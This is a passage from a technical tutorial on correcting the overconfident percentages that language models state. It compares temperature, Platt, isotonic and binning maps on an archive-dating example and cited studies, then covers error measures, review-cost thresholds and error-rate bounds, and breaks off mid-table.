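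| Model and questions | Accuracy | Limit on ECE | ECE as stated | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC | 33.7% | 0.163 | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.276 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 42.9% | 0.071 | 0.412 | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Llama3.2-1B, ARC | 26.4% | 0.236 | 0.546 | 0.240 | 0.070 |
| Llama3.2-1B, TruthfulQA | 24.8% | 0.252 | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.073 |
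| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.084 | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Gemma3-1B, TruthfulQA | 23.7% | 0.263 | 0.675 | 0.278 | 0.088 |

Shen describes all eight as within one percentage point of the limit, but in the paper's figures three of them are 1.5 to 3 points above it. Clipping may be part of the reason. At T = 100, a stated 100% clipped to 99.9999% becomes 53.4%, above the 50% the limit assumes. The main result stands, since Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 0.262 on ARC after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. The corrected percentages still barely help separate that model's right answers from its wrong ones, because their AUROC was only 0.516.

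Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations, usually by a point or two. Shen chose T by minimising ECE, the same measure used in the test, which may have given temperature scaling a small advantage. For Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, both maps raised the ECE slightly, from 0.023 to 0.033. With 200 graded answers, fitting noise can be larger than the error of a model that is already well calibrated.

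Two other studies also found that the second parameter is usually worth having, although neither used percentages that a model had stated. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used scores from token probabilities. In one test of CodeLlama-70b, ECE was 0.18 with temperature scaling and 0.04 with Platt scaling. In another, temperature scaling did better, with an ECE of 0.02 against 0.05. Yeh and colleagues had language models rate how confident the wording of an answer sounded. Averaged across five models and three sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.280 before fitting, 0.127 with temperature scaling and 0.109 with Platt scaling. The difference between the two methods was smaller than the variation between models and question sets.

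*Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing* calls temperature and Platt scaling equivalent when answers are judged only as right or wrong. But in its own formula, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero, so the two match only if the best b is zero.

The 50% limit also affects underconfident models. Some of the better models in ConfidenceBench stated 25% when they considered an answer a pure guess, but were right more often than that. A temperature above 1 would raise the 25% but lower the model's high percentages, which may also need to go up, and a temperature below 1 would do the reverse. Platt scaling with a positive b can raise both the low and high percentages.

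A single smooth curve applied to the percentage cannot correct two groups of questions that need opposite changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* fitted one temperature to all of its questions. Questions with twelve options were overconfident by 22 points, and the larger group with three to five options was underconfident by 5. The single temperature raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Fitting a separate temperature for each group solved the problem, but this requires enough graded answers in each.

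### Remapping a list of guesses

If the model gives several guesses with a probability for each, the archivist can correct the whole list at once. Tian and colleagues raise each probability to a power β and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 100%:

corrected pᵢ = pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

They choose β by minimising log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right guess. This is temperature scaling with β = 1/T. For a list of two entries, p and 1 − p, the formula gives exactly σ(x/T). A very small β gives each of k entries a probability of about 1/k, so the top guess of four can fall to about 25%, whereas a single percentage that starts above 50% can't fall below 50%.

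The formula assumes that one of the entries is right, but in the archive example the true year may be missing from the list. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 40% to 1874, 15% to 1875, 10% to 1873 and 5% to 1884, for a total of 70%. Dividing by the total raises 1874 from 40% to 57% before any correction, which is the wrong direction for an overconfident model. The archivist can add a fifth entry, "another year", with the remaining 30%. With β = 0.5, the corrected probability of 1874 is then 30%, compared with 41% without the fifth entry.

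The correction depends on the whole list of probabilities, so equal top probabilities can get different results. With β = 0.5, a 60% guess with one rival at 40% becomes 55%, but a 60% guess with three rivals at about 13% each becomes 41%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how informative the rivals' probabilities are. An archivist who only needs a probability for the top guess can fit Platt scaling to that number alone, which keeps the letters in the same order of confidence.

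### Applying softmax twice

Software for temperature scaling normally expects logits. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if someone gives it stated probabilities by mistake. The *softmax* function, which turns logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by their total. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so e raised to a probability lies between 1 and 2.72, and the resulting list is nearly flat. With k entries, no result can exceed e/(k − 1 + e), because the top entry contributes at most e and each of the others at least 1. A stated 100% becomes at most 73% with two options, 35% with six and 4% with sixty.

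A temperature well below 1 can undo the flattening, but the fitted value is then misleading. Claude 2 was overconfident when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so its fitted temperature should have been above 1. Fitting directly on the probabilities gave 0.30, which normally indicates an underconfident model. Taking the logarithm of each probability first fixes this. The true logits are unknown, but they differ from these logarithms only by a constant, which cancels in the softmax. Dividing ln p by T and applying softmax gives p^(1/T) divided by the sum of these terms over all classes, which is the formula of Tian and colleagues.

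The repaired method did not give better results. Wang and colleagues tested both versions on film reviews, on six emotions and on 60 kinds of command to a voice assistant. The table shows the averages over the three tasks.

| Model | Log loss, softmax on probabilities | Log loss, repaired | ECE, softmax on probabilities | ECE, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.031 | 1.326 | 3.3% | 4.5% |
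| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.893 | 1.418 | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1.102 | 1.572 | 5.9% | 5.6% |

Wang and colleagues argue that lower errors don't justify the direct method, because its temperature no longer has its usual meaning. That is a good reason not to interpret the temperature, but it doesn't show that the corrected probabilities are worse. For two options, applying softmax to the probabilities gives σ((2p − 1)/T), an S-shaped function of the raw confidence p, like the raw version of Platt scaling. This is a valid way to correct confidence, although it changes a list of probabilities that is already calibrated, whatever the temperature.

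Zeros in the lists probably explain much of the difference in log loss. The repaired version takes the logarithm of each probability, and zero has no logarithm, so the code first adds one billionth to every probability. For Claude 2 on the 60 commands, with a fitted temperature of 1.53, the log loss is then about 13.5 when the model gives 0% to the right label. Softmax on the probabilities, with its temperature of 0.17, turns 0% into a small but ordinary probability, and the log loss for the same mistake is about 6.

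Replacing zeros with a billionth can cause a different problem at high temperatures. Suppose a model gives one command 99%, another 1% and the remaining 58 zero. At T = 4.6, the 58 tiny values together grow to about a third of the total, and the top command falls to 50%, compared with 73% if the zeros are left out. As with a single percentage, the clipping value should be part of the map.

The percentages a model lists also don't always add up to 100%. Both Claude models' lists did for more than 95% of the film reviews and emotions, but less often for the 60 commands. Mixtral's did for 75%, 74% and 58% respectively. For a fixed set of labels, dividing by the total is a reasonable fix, and the power formula does it automatically. For open questions such as the year of a letter, a total below 100% may leave room for answers the model didn't list, and the extra entry preserves that room. A total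 above 100% can't be right for guesses that exclude one another, so the archivist has to divide by the total.

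## Fitting a staircase: binning and isotonic regression, and choosing between maps

Temperature, Platt and beta scaling assume that accuracy follows a smooth curve of a particular shape. The archivist can instead give each group of answers the accuracy measured for that group as its confidence. On a graph, this map is flat within a group and jumps between groups, like a staircase.

### One entry per stated percentage

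*Histogram binning* divides the confidence scale into bins and replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of that bin's graded answers that were right. *Temporal Probability Calibration* (2020) explains that this share also minimizes the bin's mean squared error. Bins usually have either equal widths or equal numbers of answers.

Neither choice suits a model that states a few round numbers. With ten bins of equal width, most of the archive's percentages fall exactly on a bin edge. If each bin includes its upper edge, the answers stated at 95% and 100% share a bin and both become 74% (52 of 70). If each bin includes its lower edge, the answers stated at 90% join them and all three levels become 68% (88 of 130). Either way, the archivist can no longer pick out the one level that was right 80% of the time. Bins with equal numbers of answers are impossible, because the model stated 90%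 for 60 of the 200 letters.

A lookup table with one entry per stated percentage avoids the problem. For the archive, it turns 60% into 30%, 70% into 45%, 80% into 40%, 90% into 60%, 95% into 70% and 100% into 80%. It also has no bin edges to choose. Statisticians worried about choosing edges from the same answers that supply the accuracies, and often split the data to avoid it. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved calibration guarantees for binning without the split, and showed on credit-default data that splitting makes the results noticeably worse.

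A lookup table is least reliable for percentages the model rarely states. The table maps a stated 60% to 30% based on ten letters, so that 30% has a standard error of 14 points. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* sets a target of at least ten answers per bin, which is a low minimum for an important threshold.

### Pooling levels that are out of order

In the lookup table, a letter stated at 80% gets a lower probability than one stated at 70%. *Isotonic regression* rules this out. It finds the map with the smallest squared error on the graded answers among all maps that never decrease. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as histogram binning that learns its bins from the data, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of bins. The method is much older than its use on classifiers, and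 *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) credits it to a 1955 paper by Ayer and colleagues.

The usual algorithm is called *pool adjacent violators*:

1. Put all answers with the same stated percentage in one group, sort the groups by percentage, and write down each group's accuracy.
2. Compare each group with the next one up. If the lower group has the higher accuracy, merge the two and give them their combined accuracy.
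3. Compare the merged group with the one below it, and merge again if they are now out of order.
4. Stop when accuracy never falls from one group to the next.

In order of stated confidence, the archive's groups start with accuracies of 30%, 45%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Because 45% is above 40%, the groups stated at 70% and 80% merge. Together they have 9 + 16 = 25 correct answers out of 60, or 42%. That is between 30% and 60%, so the algorithm stops at 30%, 42%, 42%, 60%, 70% and 80%. One merge can cause another. If five of the ten letters stated at 60% had been right, the three lowest groups would all have merged at 43% (30 of 70).

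Merging minimises squared error. Assigning probability p to a group of n answers with accuracy q adds n(p − q)² to the total squared error, so each group would ideally get its own accuracy. When two neighbouring groups are out of order, the best value the rule allows for both is their combined accuracy. The same staircase also minimises log loss.

The code below uses the settings from *Pinocchio*, which keep every output between 1% and 99%. A percentage outside the range of the calibration set gets the same output as the nearest end of that range.

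```python
from sklearn.isotonic import IsotonicRegression

iso = IsotonicRegression(y_min=0.01, y_max=0.99, out_of_bounds="clip")
iso.fit(stated, correct)
corrected = iso.predict(new_stated)
```

Methods differ in how they map a percentage that falls between two known levels. Suppose the model states 85% on a new letter, which it never did on the first 200. The definition in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration* extends the step below up to the next known level, so 85% becomes 42%. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* takes the step above and returns 60%. The scikit-learn library draws a straight line between the two and returns 51%. An archivist who switches software could therefore change the result by 18 points without noticing.

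### Why a Brier score of 0.221 is too good

On the 200 graded letters, the isotonic staircase has a Brier score of 0.221 and an ECE of zero. The lookup table has the same scores to three decimals, and Platt scaling has a Brier score of 0.223. These scores don't show that the staircases are better, because they come from the same answers that set the height of each step. The zero ECE is uninformative because each step is set to the accuracy of its own group. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* proves the converse, that any procedure with perfect calibration on its own fitting data must be a form of binning.

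A fairer test is to fit the map on 199 letters, score the remaining letter, and repeat this for all 200.

| Map | Brier score on the fitting data | Brier score, leaving one letter out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| Platt scaling | 0.223 | 0.227 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.221 | 0.233 |
| Lookup table | 0.221 | 0.235 |

The order of the maps reverses on new data because each separately estimated step lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by about q(1 − q)/n and raises it on new data by the same amount, where q is the accuracy at that step and n is the total number of answers. For the archive, this is about 0.001 per step. The lookup table has six steps, so its score on the fitting data is about 0.013 better than its expected score on new letters. Platt scaling has two parameters, so its gap is about a third as large. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) gives a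 general version for histogram binning, in which the squared calibration error on new data grows roughly with the number of bins divided by the number of answers.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* measured the same effect on a model's published probabilities. Isotonic regression and histogram binning both had a calibration error of 0.000 on their fitting data, but 0.108 and 0.059 respectively on held-out answers. Platt scaling's error rose from 0.035 to 0.078. A single split of the data gives a noisy test, so the tutorial repeated the test with ten splits. The average errors were 0.074 for isotonic regression, 0.076 for histogram binning and 0.046 for Platt scaling.

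The ends of the staircase are the least reliable part. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which is about insurance pricing, notes that isotonic regression tends to overfit there. If the archive's model had stated 50% on a single letter and been wrong, isotonic regression would turn every later 50% into 0%, because there would be no lower group to merge it with. In the tutorial, the staircase for the smallest type of question, which had 25 answers, returned exactly 0 or 1 every time. Limiting the outputs to between 1% and 99% prevents an infinite log loss but doesn't make such a step accurate.

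### Losing levels to ties

Once levels are merged, no threshold can separate them. In the archive, the merge removes the threshold that gave 85% coverage. This loss is harmless, because the letters stated at 70% were right at least as often as those stated at 80%. AUROC on the 200 letters rises slightly, from 0.668 to 0.670. Isotonic regression merges only levels that are out of order in the fitting data, so AUROC can never fall there. It can fall on new answers, because some of those levels were out of order only by chance.

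When stated confidence barely predicts accuracy, isotonic regression merges confidence levels mostly because of chance. In Shen's tests on eleven small models, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct levels to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept all of them in all 22 combinations of model and question set. Many of these models had an AUROC near 0.5, so their accuracy hardly rose with stated confidence, and small random dips were enough to merge levels. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* reports the same problem with insurance data. It recommends isotonic regression for inspecting a model's calibration but describes it as often too crude for setting prices.

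In Shen's worst cases only one level was left, so the user could only accept every answer or none. The fitted staircase probably had more than one step, but nearly every test answer fell on the same one. Shen's Platt slopes were all positive, and a positive slope rules out a completely flat staircase on the same data. Shen used Platt scaling for the rest of the study, partly because the study's error guarantee for thresholds doesn't extend to isotonic regression.

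The simplest repair is to break ties by the stated percentage, so that the archivist reviews letters stated at 70% before those stated at 80% even though both now have 42%. Another is to interpolate. *MLPlatt* (2026), a study of ranking models, describes a version of isotonic regression that fits the staircase to binned data and then draws straight lines between the steps. If the archivist places the merged 42% at 77%, the average stated confidence of its 60 letters, the interpolated map turns 70% into 37% and 80% into 46%. Platt scaling gives nearly the same values, 39% and 47%.

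### Comparisons on question answering

*Wired for Overconfidence* has the most direct comparison of maps on stated confidence. The table shows each map's ECE on the half of the answers not used for fitting.

| Map | Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.176 | 0.555 |
| Temperature | 0.302 | 0.245 | 0.021 | 0.304 |
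| Platt | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Isotonic | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Histogram | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 0.033 |

Platt scaling did best in three columns and was close to the best in the fourth. Temperature scaling failed on the two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen, probably because it can't move a percentage across 50%.

The staircase results are harder to believe. PopQA and MMLU each have about 14,000 questions, so a histogram map with fifteen bins, fitted on one half, should be off by about 2 points on the other. In *Wired for Overconfidence* it was off by 15 points on PopQA and 23 on MMLU, where it did worse than no correction. If the two halves had differed systematically, Platt scaling would have done badly too, but its ECE was 0.008 and 0.026. A flaw in how the researchers fitted or applied the bins is more likely. The table is therefore good evidence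 for Platt over temperature scaling but weak evidence against staircases.

In Shen's comparison, isotonic regression had the lower ECE in 12 of the 22 combinations, Platt scaling had the lower ECE in seven, and the two tied in three. The average ECE fell from 0.343 for the stated percentages to 0.055 with Platt scaling and 0.051 with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression's small advantage means little, because a staircase with one or two steps can have a low ECE just by reproducing the model's average accuracy.

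*Pinocchio* reports all three measures for stated confidence on 1,953 replies.

| Map | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Platt | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Isotonic | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |

The Brier scores are almost identical, so using either map mattered far more than which one was used. The ECE of 0.009 may be too low, because *Pinocchio* describes fitting the maps on half of the replies but gives results for all of them. If the score includes the half used for fitting, isotonic regression benefits most. The comparison also puts Platt scaling at a disadvantage, because it uses the version that takes the raw confidence as input, with the library's default penalty on the slope.

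*Pinocchio* also fitted both maps to its own network's score, which takes many more distinct values than a stated percentage. With 100 graded answers from each of four open models, the average ECE was 0.058 for isotonic regression and 0.076 for Platt scaling. When the researchers left whole subject areas out of the network's training and fitted the maps on about 100 answers from those areas, Platt scaling did better, with an ECE of 0.050 against 0.080. On a third set of answers, isotonic regression lowered AUROC from 0.874 to 0.866 because it gave some answers the same score, while Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged.

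Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compared temperature, Platt, beta and isotonic maps on percentages stated by Llama 3.3 70B. They used a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins, which avoids the problem of percentages on bin edges. For the 684 questions from TruthfulQA, they fitted the maps on nine tenths, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 20 different splits. They present the results in charts, where the bars for uncorrected confidence run off the scale, and do not rank the maps. They counted any reply without a valid answer and percentage as a wrong answer stated at 100%. This may have affected the fits, because it pulls down the top of any map for a model that often breaks the format.

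Other comparisons are mixed too. Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most on mathematics questions, using confidence from token probabilities. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* cites CalArena, a 2026 comparison with about 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, in which smooth maps beat those based on binning.

A map can also make calibration worse when little needs correcting. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of three models on seven datasets. ECE fell in 19 of the 21 cases, including one drop from 0.549 to 0.021, but rose in the other two, from 0.014 to 0.019 and from 0.005 to 0.026. The study measures confidence against a model's capability on a question, not against a single reply, so its ECE values aren't directly comparable with the others.

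### Choosing by labels, levels and shape

The error added by estimating each step gives a rough way to choose between maps. Platt scaling has estimation error from only two parameters, but it also has error wherever its curve differs from the true one. If that difference is typically 3 percentage points, a six-entry lookup table has the better expected Brier score only above about 1,000 graded answers. If it is 5 points, about 360 are enough. A twenty-entry table needs about 4,400 answers in the first case and 1,600 in the second. Isotonic regression needs somewhat fewer, because merging leaves it with fewer steps.

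| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The reliability diagram is already within a few points of the diagonal | No map |
| Fewer than about 50 graded answers, or only a handful of wrong ones | More grading; until then, temperature scaling if accuracy is well above 50% |
| From 50 to several hundred graded answers | Platt scaling |
| A few distinct levels with at least 100 answers each | Lookup table, or isotonic regression if accuracy should never fall |
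| Many levels, over 1,000 answers, and a bend that Platt scaling misses | Isotonic regression with interpolation |

These limits are approximate. The archivist can check for a bend by comparing the Platt curve with the accuracy at each level. In the archive, the largest difference is about 7 points, at a stated confidence of 80%. Every difference is smaller than the standard error of that level's accuracy, so the archivist has no reason to prefer a staircase based on these 200 letters.

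A reliability diagram needs more care if accuracy falls anywhere as stated confidence rises. Suppose only 16 of the 30 letters stated at 100% had been right, or 53%, against 70% at a stated 95%. Isotonic regression would merge the two levels at 63%. As *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration* notes, the method doesn't need accuracy to rise with confidence to be calibrated, and 63% is correct for the 70 letters together. But the archivist could no longer see that the letters stated at 95% were right more often. The gap of 17 points has a standard error of 12, so it could be chance, and merging is the safer choice. With four times as many letters, the standard error would be 6 points, and a gap of that size would probably be real.

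Accuracy sometimes really does dip as the stated percentage rises. In *Pinocchio*, isotonic regression raised the AUROC for Qwen3.5 from 0.569 to 0.659, but hardly changed it for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. A map that never decreases can raise AUROC only by turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties, so some of Qwen3.5's lower percentages must have gone with more accurate answers than some higher ones.

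A real dip should first be checked for a cause. It can come from refusals that carry a high percentage, or from a group of difficult questions on which the model always states 100%. Removing the refusals, or fitting a separate map for that group, solves the problem better than a more flexible curve. If no cause turns up, one option is the near-isotonic regression that *Temporal Probability Calibration* describes, which allows some decreases and averages many fits to limit overfitting. A lookup table can also follow the dip, but it changes the order of the answers, so the archivist should compare its AUROC with that of the stated percentages on letters held out from the fit.

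## Checking the map and setting a threshold

Before using the Platt curve on the other 9,800 letters, the archivist needs to know whether its corrected percentages are accurate and which letters to accept. The best test is to grade a new random sample of letters. If grading more letters is impractical, the archivist can fit the curve on four fifths of the 200 letters already graded, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for testing. The archivist then refits the curve on all 200 to get the final version.

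Users have to run this check themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Comparing the map with a constant

The first step is to draw a new reliability diagram from the corrected probabilities of the test letters. Some scatter around the diagonal is unavoidable. If the map turns a stated 100% into 83%, and that is exactly right, the accuracy of 30 test letters could still fall anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Several neighbouring points on the same side of the diagonal are a stronger sign than a single point off it that the curve has the wrong shape.

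The Brier score and log loss then measure the map as a whole. Both depend on how hard the questions are, so neither means much alone. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) recommends dividing each score by that of a constant prediction equal to the overall accuracy. A ratio above 1 means the percentages are worse than that constant prediction. The table shows the result for the archive's 200 letters, with a stated 100% clipped to 99% for the log loss.

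| Probability given | Brier score | Ratio to constant | Log loss | Ratio to constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.310 | 1.27 | 0.955 | 1.40 |
| 58% for every letter | 0.244 | 1 | 0.680 | 1 |
| Platt scaling | 0.223 | 0.92 | 0.637 | 0.94 |

Replacing every stated percentage with the same number accounts for three quarters of the improvement in the Brier score. Using the ranking of the letters lowers the score by only another 0.021. When each letter is left out of the fit in turn, Platt scaling scores 0.227 and the constant scores 0.246. The difference of 0.019 has a standard error of about 0.009, so the ranking probably helps, but 200 letters are too few to measure precisely how much.

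It is easier to test whether the map beats the original percentages. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied after each test question, by more than 1 if the map has the smaller squared error and by less than 1 if it has the larger. If the map is no better on average, the expected stake never rises above 1, so the chance that it ends at 20 or more is at most 5%. In 47,400 replays of stored results, this test adopted a better score 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a test based on a standard error bound, and neither test adopted a worse one.

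ECE is a poor main measure, because always stating 58% gets a perfect score and the ECE value depends on how the letters are grouped. On the letters used for fitting, the Platt map's ECE is 0.039 by stated level but 0.020 with five equal slices. Even a perfect map with these six outputs would have an ECE of about 0.06 on 200 new letters, because chance would make each level's measured accuracy differ a little from its true value.

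Comparisons between maps depend less on the grouping rule than ECE values do. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* computed ECE under five grouping rules. The ECE of the model's published probabilities was between 0.133 and 0.156, but under every rule isotonic regression had a lower ECE than the published probabilities, and temperature scaling had a lower ECE than isotonic regression.

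Ferrer and Ramos go further and argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging a finished system. If one system has a lower ECE and another makes fewer errors, those two numbers don't show which is better, but a single Brier score or log loss does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report a calibration score beside its main result. For the archivist, the Brier score is better for choosing a map, and the diagram helps find where a map goes wrong.

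### What no map of the percentage can repair

Dey and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a corrected score into three parts:

squared error = outcome noise + information the score hides + mapping error.

*Outcome noise* is the uncertainty that would remain even if the user made the best use of all available information about the question and answer. *Hidden information* is the variation in the true chance of being right among answers with the same score. *Mapping error* is the average squared difference between the corrected probability and the actual accuracy at each score. Mapping scores to corrected probabilities can reduce only the mapping error.

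In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and 80% of the answers are correct. The wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. The squared error is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Changing every 0.9 to 0.8 removes the mapping error and gives 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The ECE is now zero, but anyone who looked at the units could predict every mistake. All of the remaining 0.16 comes from hidden information, and replacing 0.8 with another single number can't reduce it.

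Mapping error made up 0.088 of the archive's original 0.310, and Platt scaling leaves less than 0.002 of that error. The other 0.221 comes from outcome noise and hidden information, and we can't tell from the percentages alone how much is due to each. Suppose that the 24 wrong letters at a stated 90% all came from one correspondent who wrote the year in an unusual way, and that the 36 correct ones came from other people. The map would still give all 60 letters 57%, but an archivist who noticed the pattern could accept those 36 outright.

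Statisticians call this hidden variation *grouping loss*. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, found substantial grouping loss in language models' answers to questions, but less in larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions. Tuning can therefore reduce grouping loss, even though it often makes stated percentages too high.

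Dey and colleagues searched for groups of answers whose accuracy differed from their corrected scores. One group contained 510 very long answers by a small Qwen model to mathematics problems. Their mean original score was 0.92, but only 1.2% were right. The researchers read 20 of the long answers, and each had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before giving a final result. A simple length check would have caught nearly all of them. The scores came from token probabilities, but cut-off replies can make stated percentages unreliable too.

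The archivist can look for such groups by sorting the test letters by decade, language, correspondent or reply length, and comparing the mean corrected probability with the accuracy in each group. The accuracy of a group of 25 letters has a standard error of about 10 points, so only large gaps will be detectable. Among 20 groups, about one will show a gap of two standard errors by chance, so any rule based on a gap needs testing on new letters.

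### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that accepting a wrong year costs 1 unit and having a person check a letter costs c units, and that the person always finds the right year. Accepting a letter with corrected probability ĉ has an expected cost of 1 − ĉ, and reviewing it costs c. The cheaper choice is to accept when

ĉ ≥ 1 − c.

If a wrong year costs five times as much as a review, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. The table shows the average cost per letter when the archivist applies this rule to the archive's 200 letters using the stated percentages, the Platt probabilities and the constant 58%.

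| Review cost c | Threshold | Stated percentages | Platt scaling | 58% for every letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.245 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.360 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.400 | 0.285 | 0.300 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.420 | 0.385 | 0.420 |

Using the stated percentages to decide which letters to review costs more than reviewing every letter until a review costs nearly half as much as an error. Platt scaling avoids that loss, but at a review cost of 0.2 errors it costs the same as reviewing every letter. It accepts the 30 letters stated at 100% without review, and the six wrong years among them cost as much as 30 reviews. The map saves more when errors cost less relative to reviews.

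An archivist may instead want to limit the error rate among all accepted letters. This allows a lower threshold, because accurate letters near the top make up for less accurate ones near the bottom. With a limit of 30%, the archivist could accept all 70 letters stated at 95% or above, of which 26% are wrong. The cost rule with c = 0.3 would accept only the 30 stated at 100%, because the map gives letters at 95% a probability of 67%.

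### A lower Brier score with worse decisions

The Brier score is closely related to these costs. Ferrer and Ramos explain that such scores average the cost of decisions over a range of possible costs. For the accept-or-review rule, the average over all review costs from 0 to 1 is

½ × Brier score + ½ × the model's error rate.

For a right answer with probability p, the user pays c whenever c is below 1 − p, which averages (1 − p)²/2 across all review costs. For a wrong answer, the user also pays 1 whenever c is at least 1 − p, which adds p to the average and brings it to (1 + p²)/2. Averaging over all the answers gives the formula. A map with a lower Brier score therefore costs less on average across all review costs, but it can cost more at the user's actual review cost.

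Dey and colleagues give examples from a small Qwen model's answers to 598 mathematics problems. The original score came from token probabilities. They also had the same model judge each answer as true or false in a second pass, which gave a *verifier score*. None of their scores were percentages stated by a model. The table shows the cost per answer at three review costs.

| Score | Squared error | Cost, c = 0.10 | Cost, c = 0.25 | Cost, c = 0.50 |
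|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.260 | 0.268 |
| Original, after Platt scaling | 0.201 | 0.100 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Verifier | 0.197 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.235 |
| Verifier, after Platt scaling | 0.155 | 0.115 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Review everything | – | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The uncorrected verifier score had a lower squared error than the original score, but at a review cost of 0.10 its overall cost was much higher because using it meant accepting 89% of the answers. Platt scaling of the original score lowered the squared error but slightly raised the overall cost at a review cost of 0.25, where using it meant accepting every answer. That increase amounts to about five answers and could be chance. At a review cost of 0.10, even the best score in the table did worse than reviewing everything, so the archivist should always include reviewing everything in the comparison.

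A tiny change in a map can also change thousands of decisions. In another experiment, Dey and colleagues took scores from a separate program trained to predict correctness, mapped them to probabilities, and accepted answers at 0.90 or above. With the first map, the highest output for the Qwen model was 0.900015, and 73% of the answers passed. They then refitted the map for harder problems, using a method that needs no grades from those problems. The highest output fell to 0.899516, so no answers passed. The squared error changed only from 0.15117 to 0.15109, a difference well within chance.

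This case doesn't show that the decisions got worse. The predictions used for fitting were about 5 points too high for the highest-scoring answers, so the accepted answers may have been right only about 85% of the time. If so, reviewing them all at a cost of 0.10 was the better choice. The archive has a similar problem at a threshold of 80%, where two maps with almost the same Brier score lead to different decisions. Platt scaling on the logit turns a stated 100% into 83% and accepts 30 letters, while Platt scaling on the raw confidence turns it into 74% and accepts none.

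One way to avoid this problem is to choose the threshold without the map, by comparing the costs of several thresholds on the original percentages. When Dey and colleagues gave both methods the same graded answers, thresholds fitted directly to the original score had a lower average cost than thresholds on the remapped score in 23 of 24 settings. The scores came from a trained predictor that was already well calibrated, so remapping could improve them only a little. A corrected probability is still more convenient when the cost of a review changes, because the archivist can work out the new threshold without repeating the comparison.

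### A guaranteed limit on the error rate

The error rate among accepted test letters is only an estimate. If 30 accepted letters contain no errors, the true error rate could still be well above zero. The 1934 *Clopper-Pearson bound* gives an upper limit on the true rate.

Suppose the archivist fixes a threshold before looking at the grades, and that n test letters reach it, of which k are wrong. If the letters are independent random draws and the true error rate is R, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is

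Σ (n choose i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

This chance falls as R rises. The bound U is the value of R at which the chance equals δ, usually 5%. If the true rate were above U, the chance of a result this good would be less than 5%. If the archivist always reports that the error rate is at most U, the report will therefore be wrong at most 5% of the time.

With no errors, the sum has only one term, so (1 − U)ⁿ = δ and U = 1 − δ^(1/n). For 30 letters, U = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%. The table shows how many errors the archivist can allow while keeping the bound within a limit.

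| Accepted test letters | Errors allowed, 20% limit | Errors allowed, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
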